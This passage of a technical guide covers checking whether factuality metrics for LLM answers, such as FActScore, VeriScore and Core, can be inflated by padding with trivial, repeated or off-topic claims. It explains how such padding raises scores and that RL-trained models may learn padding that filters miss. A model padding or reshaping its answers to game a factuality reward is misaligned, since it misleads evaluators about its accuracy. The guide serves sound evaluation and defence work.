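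If the score rises by about the predicted amount, the metric gives padding full credit. A smaller rise means a filter removed some of the padding, and no change means the metric resists this kind of padding. A fall is harder to interpret, because the verifier may be rejecting true statements only because the evidence source doesn't mention them. With a different source, the same padding could raise the score.

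For accurate models, the effect of padding can be too small to see when the whole answer is scored again. Adding ten claims that are certain to pass to a 26-claim answer raises its score by 12.8 points if its original precision is 0.54, but by only 1.4 points if it is 0.95. Keeping the original claims and verdicts and scoring only the appended sentences makes such a small change visible.

A metric that fails this test may still have given a fair score to a model that didn't pad.

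### 4. Read a sample of claims

An appendix table in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives examples of what a reader might find, all from biographies scored with VeriScore. It does not report how often they occur.

In an answer about the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted three song titles from a list and marked each one as supported, although a title alone isn't a claim. Removing the titles changes the printed excerpt from four supported entries out of five to one out of two. In the answer about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, the claim that she was a community leader appears twice, with "a" the first time and "an" the second, so a search for identical text would miss the repetition. Counting the claim once changes the printed excerpt from three supported claims out of four to two out of three. All four claims in the excerpt about the garden designer Diego Suarez are supported,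 but they are about garden designers in general, for example that they consider the soil type.

Judging repetition requires the full claim list of each answer, but trivial and off-topic claims are better judged by sampling single claims from many answers. If 20 of 100 sampled claims are padding, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. The sample should include both claims the filter removed and claims it kept. The drop in step 2 overstates the padding if many of the removed claims are useful, and understates it if many of the kept claims are empty.

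Two readers are better than one because they sometimes judge the same claim differently. When two of the researchers labelled 300 claims independently, they agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare for support and 84% of those they could compare for relevance. Both judged that 24 of the 300 weren't claims.

Rejected claims are worth reading too, because some may be true. Where the two researchers agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A model could therefore raise its score by replacing true but poorly documented claims with well-documented ones, without making fewer errors.

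### 5. Compare the gain with the noise

Amatya and colleagues measured how much a score can change when the answers stay the same:

| Change in scoring | Score affected | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| K raised from 5 to 29 | F1@K, untrained model, biographies | 0.442 | 0.331 |
| Subject's Wikipedia article used instead of web search | Precision, untrained model, biographies | 0.351 | 0.140 |
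| Answers without claims left out instead of counted as zero | Precision, FAITH, Alpaca-Fact | 0.101 | 0.781 |

The values of K are medians from different groups of models in the same study, so a researcher might really choose any of them. The ranking on biographies was the same at every K, but the one significant gain from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

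The change of evidence affected the ranking. The Wikipedia articles supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and two of the trained models moved from below the untrained one to above it. FAITH's jump comes from its very short answers. The two figures imply that only about 13% of its answers contained any claims, and leaving out the rest turned one of the worst scores into the best.

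Running every model through the same pipeline removes much of this noise, but a verifier's errors can still differ between models. In the original FActScore study, human checkers scored PerplexityAI 29 points higher than InstructGPT. When Lage and Ostermann had open models verify the same claims, the gap was 15 points with Olmo and 10 with Qwen. Qwen's score was almost exactly right for InstructGPT but 19 points too low for PerplexityAI.

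The size of a gain doesn't show whether it is real. Amatya and colleagues first scored two models separately and measured a gain of 2.72 points in F1@100 for FactAlign. When they scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, the two scores differed by 1.51 points, with an interval from −2.05 to 5.04, so the gain could have been noise. They then scored both models together on 190 prompts and compared them prompt by prompt. The gain was almost the same, at 2.68 points, but the interval ran from 1.28 to 4.15, which excludes zero.

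If a gain is no larger than the variation between repeated scoring runs, it isn't evidence of improvement. If it appears with only one K or one evidence source, it depends on that choice. A gain that remains in a paired comparison shows that the two models differ on this metric, but the difference may be due to padding, so the earlier checks are still necessary. Such a gain also doesn't show that the training method works in general, because another training run might turn out differently. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once.

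### Which safeguards stop which padding

"Stopped" in this table means that the padding can't raise the score as long as the classifiers and labels are correct.

| Safeguard | Trivial claims | Repeated claims | Off-topic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, default settings | partly stopped | stopped | missed |
| Core with the informativeness weight | stopped | stopped | missed |
| Core with informativeness and relevance weights | stopped | stopped | partly stopped |
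| Merging claims that rest on the same evidence | partly stopped | stopped | missed |
| TriQua's removal of repeated units | missed | partly stopped | missed |
| VITAL, share of vital claims supported | stopped | missed | stopped |
| VITAL, any unsupported vital claim | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| SAFE's relevance check | missed | missed | stopped |
| VeriScore's limit to verifiable claims | partly stopped | missed | missed |
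| Checking each sentence against the question alone | partly stopped | missed | missed |
| F1@K or a length penalty | missed | missed | missed |
| Judge of overall quality as part of the reward | partly stopped | partly stopped | partly stopped |
| Recall against a fixed list of facts | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| Reward of 1 for no contradictions, otherwise 0 | stopped | stopped | stopped |

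Three safeguards stop all three kinds of padding. Two of them, the stricter VITAL score and the all-or-nothing reward, favour answers that leave information out, and the third needs a prepared list. For questions without a list, evaluators can cover all three kinds by combining Core and the informativeness weight with a relevance check on each claim, but distinct easy facts and vague wording would still pass.

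### Comparing models or training them

To compare finished models, it may be enough to report precision before and after filtering, the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, and the refusal rate. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting relevance-aware scores with claim counts and refusal rates. A reader can then see whether a model with high precision makes many more claims but no fewer errors, and decide whether the extra claims are useful. A mistaken filter does limited damage because the unfiltered score is still available.

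Reporting claim counts separately does not affect what a model learns in training, so the safeguard has to be part of the reward. Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend adjustments such as Core, especially where models can optimise against the metric.

With DPO, researchers can filter the claims once, when they build the preference pairs, so the filter can be slow. Reinforcement learning needs a filter fast enough to check new answers as the model generates them, and the model may learn to produce padding that the filter misses. Repeating steps 2 to 4 during training, with a different filter from the one in the reward, would help detect this.

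Choosing the highest-scoring of many saved versions of a model creates a weaker form of the same pressure, because it favours whichever version pads most. A filtered score is better for this choice too.

### Available software

Jiang and colleagues distribute Core's Python package through GitHub without numbered releases, so anyone reporting a Core-filtered score should record which version of the code they used. The package still seems to be under development. Its page listed 13 changes in March 2026, and an unofficial copy from April lists 18. In the newer instructions, Jiang and colleagues add the missing commas to the biography example and explain how to run a larger entailment model on a server. The package can save entailment judgments to disk, which helps when rescoring the same claims. By default, it still gives every claim equal weight.

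The original FActScore package is less active. According to Ecosyste.ms's October 2024 record, the code had last changed that May, and 18 issues were open. One of the package's two recommended configurations needs the first Llama model, whose weights Lage and Ostermann describe as no longer easily accessible.

Lage and Ostermann's replacement, OpenFActScore, has public code and works with any compatible model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The paper doesn't describe a filter for padding. They also chose their splitter by matching each extracted claim to the most similar human-written one, which doesn't penalise a splitter for returning the same claim several times. It would be sensible to add Core between the splitter and the verifier. Users should check when the code last changed before relying on OpenFActScore.

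OpenFactCheck is a Python library for building a custom fact-checking pipeline and testing the checker. In June 2026, OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, found that the library had automated tests and had been updated the day before. OpenTrain could not verify any benchmark results for it, so a new user should first run it on claims that people have already checked.
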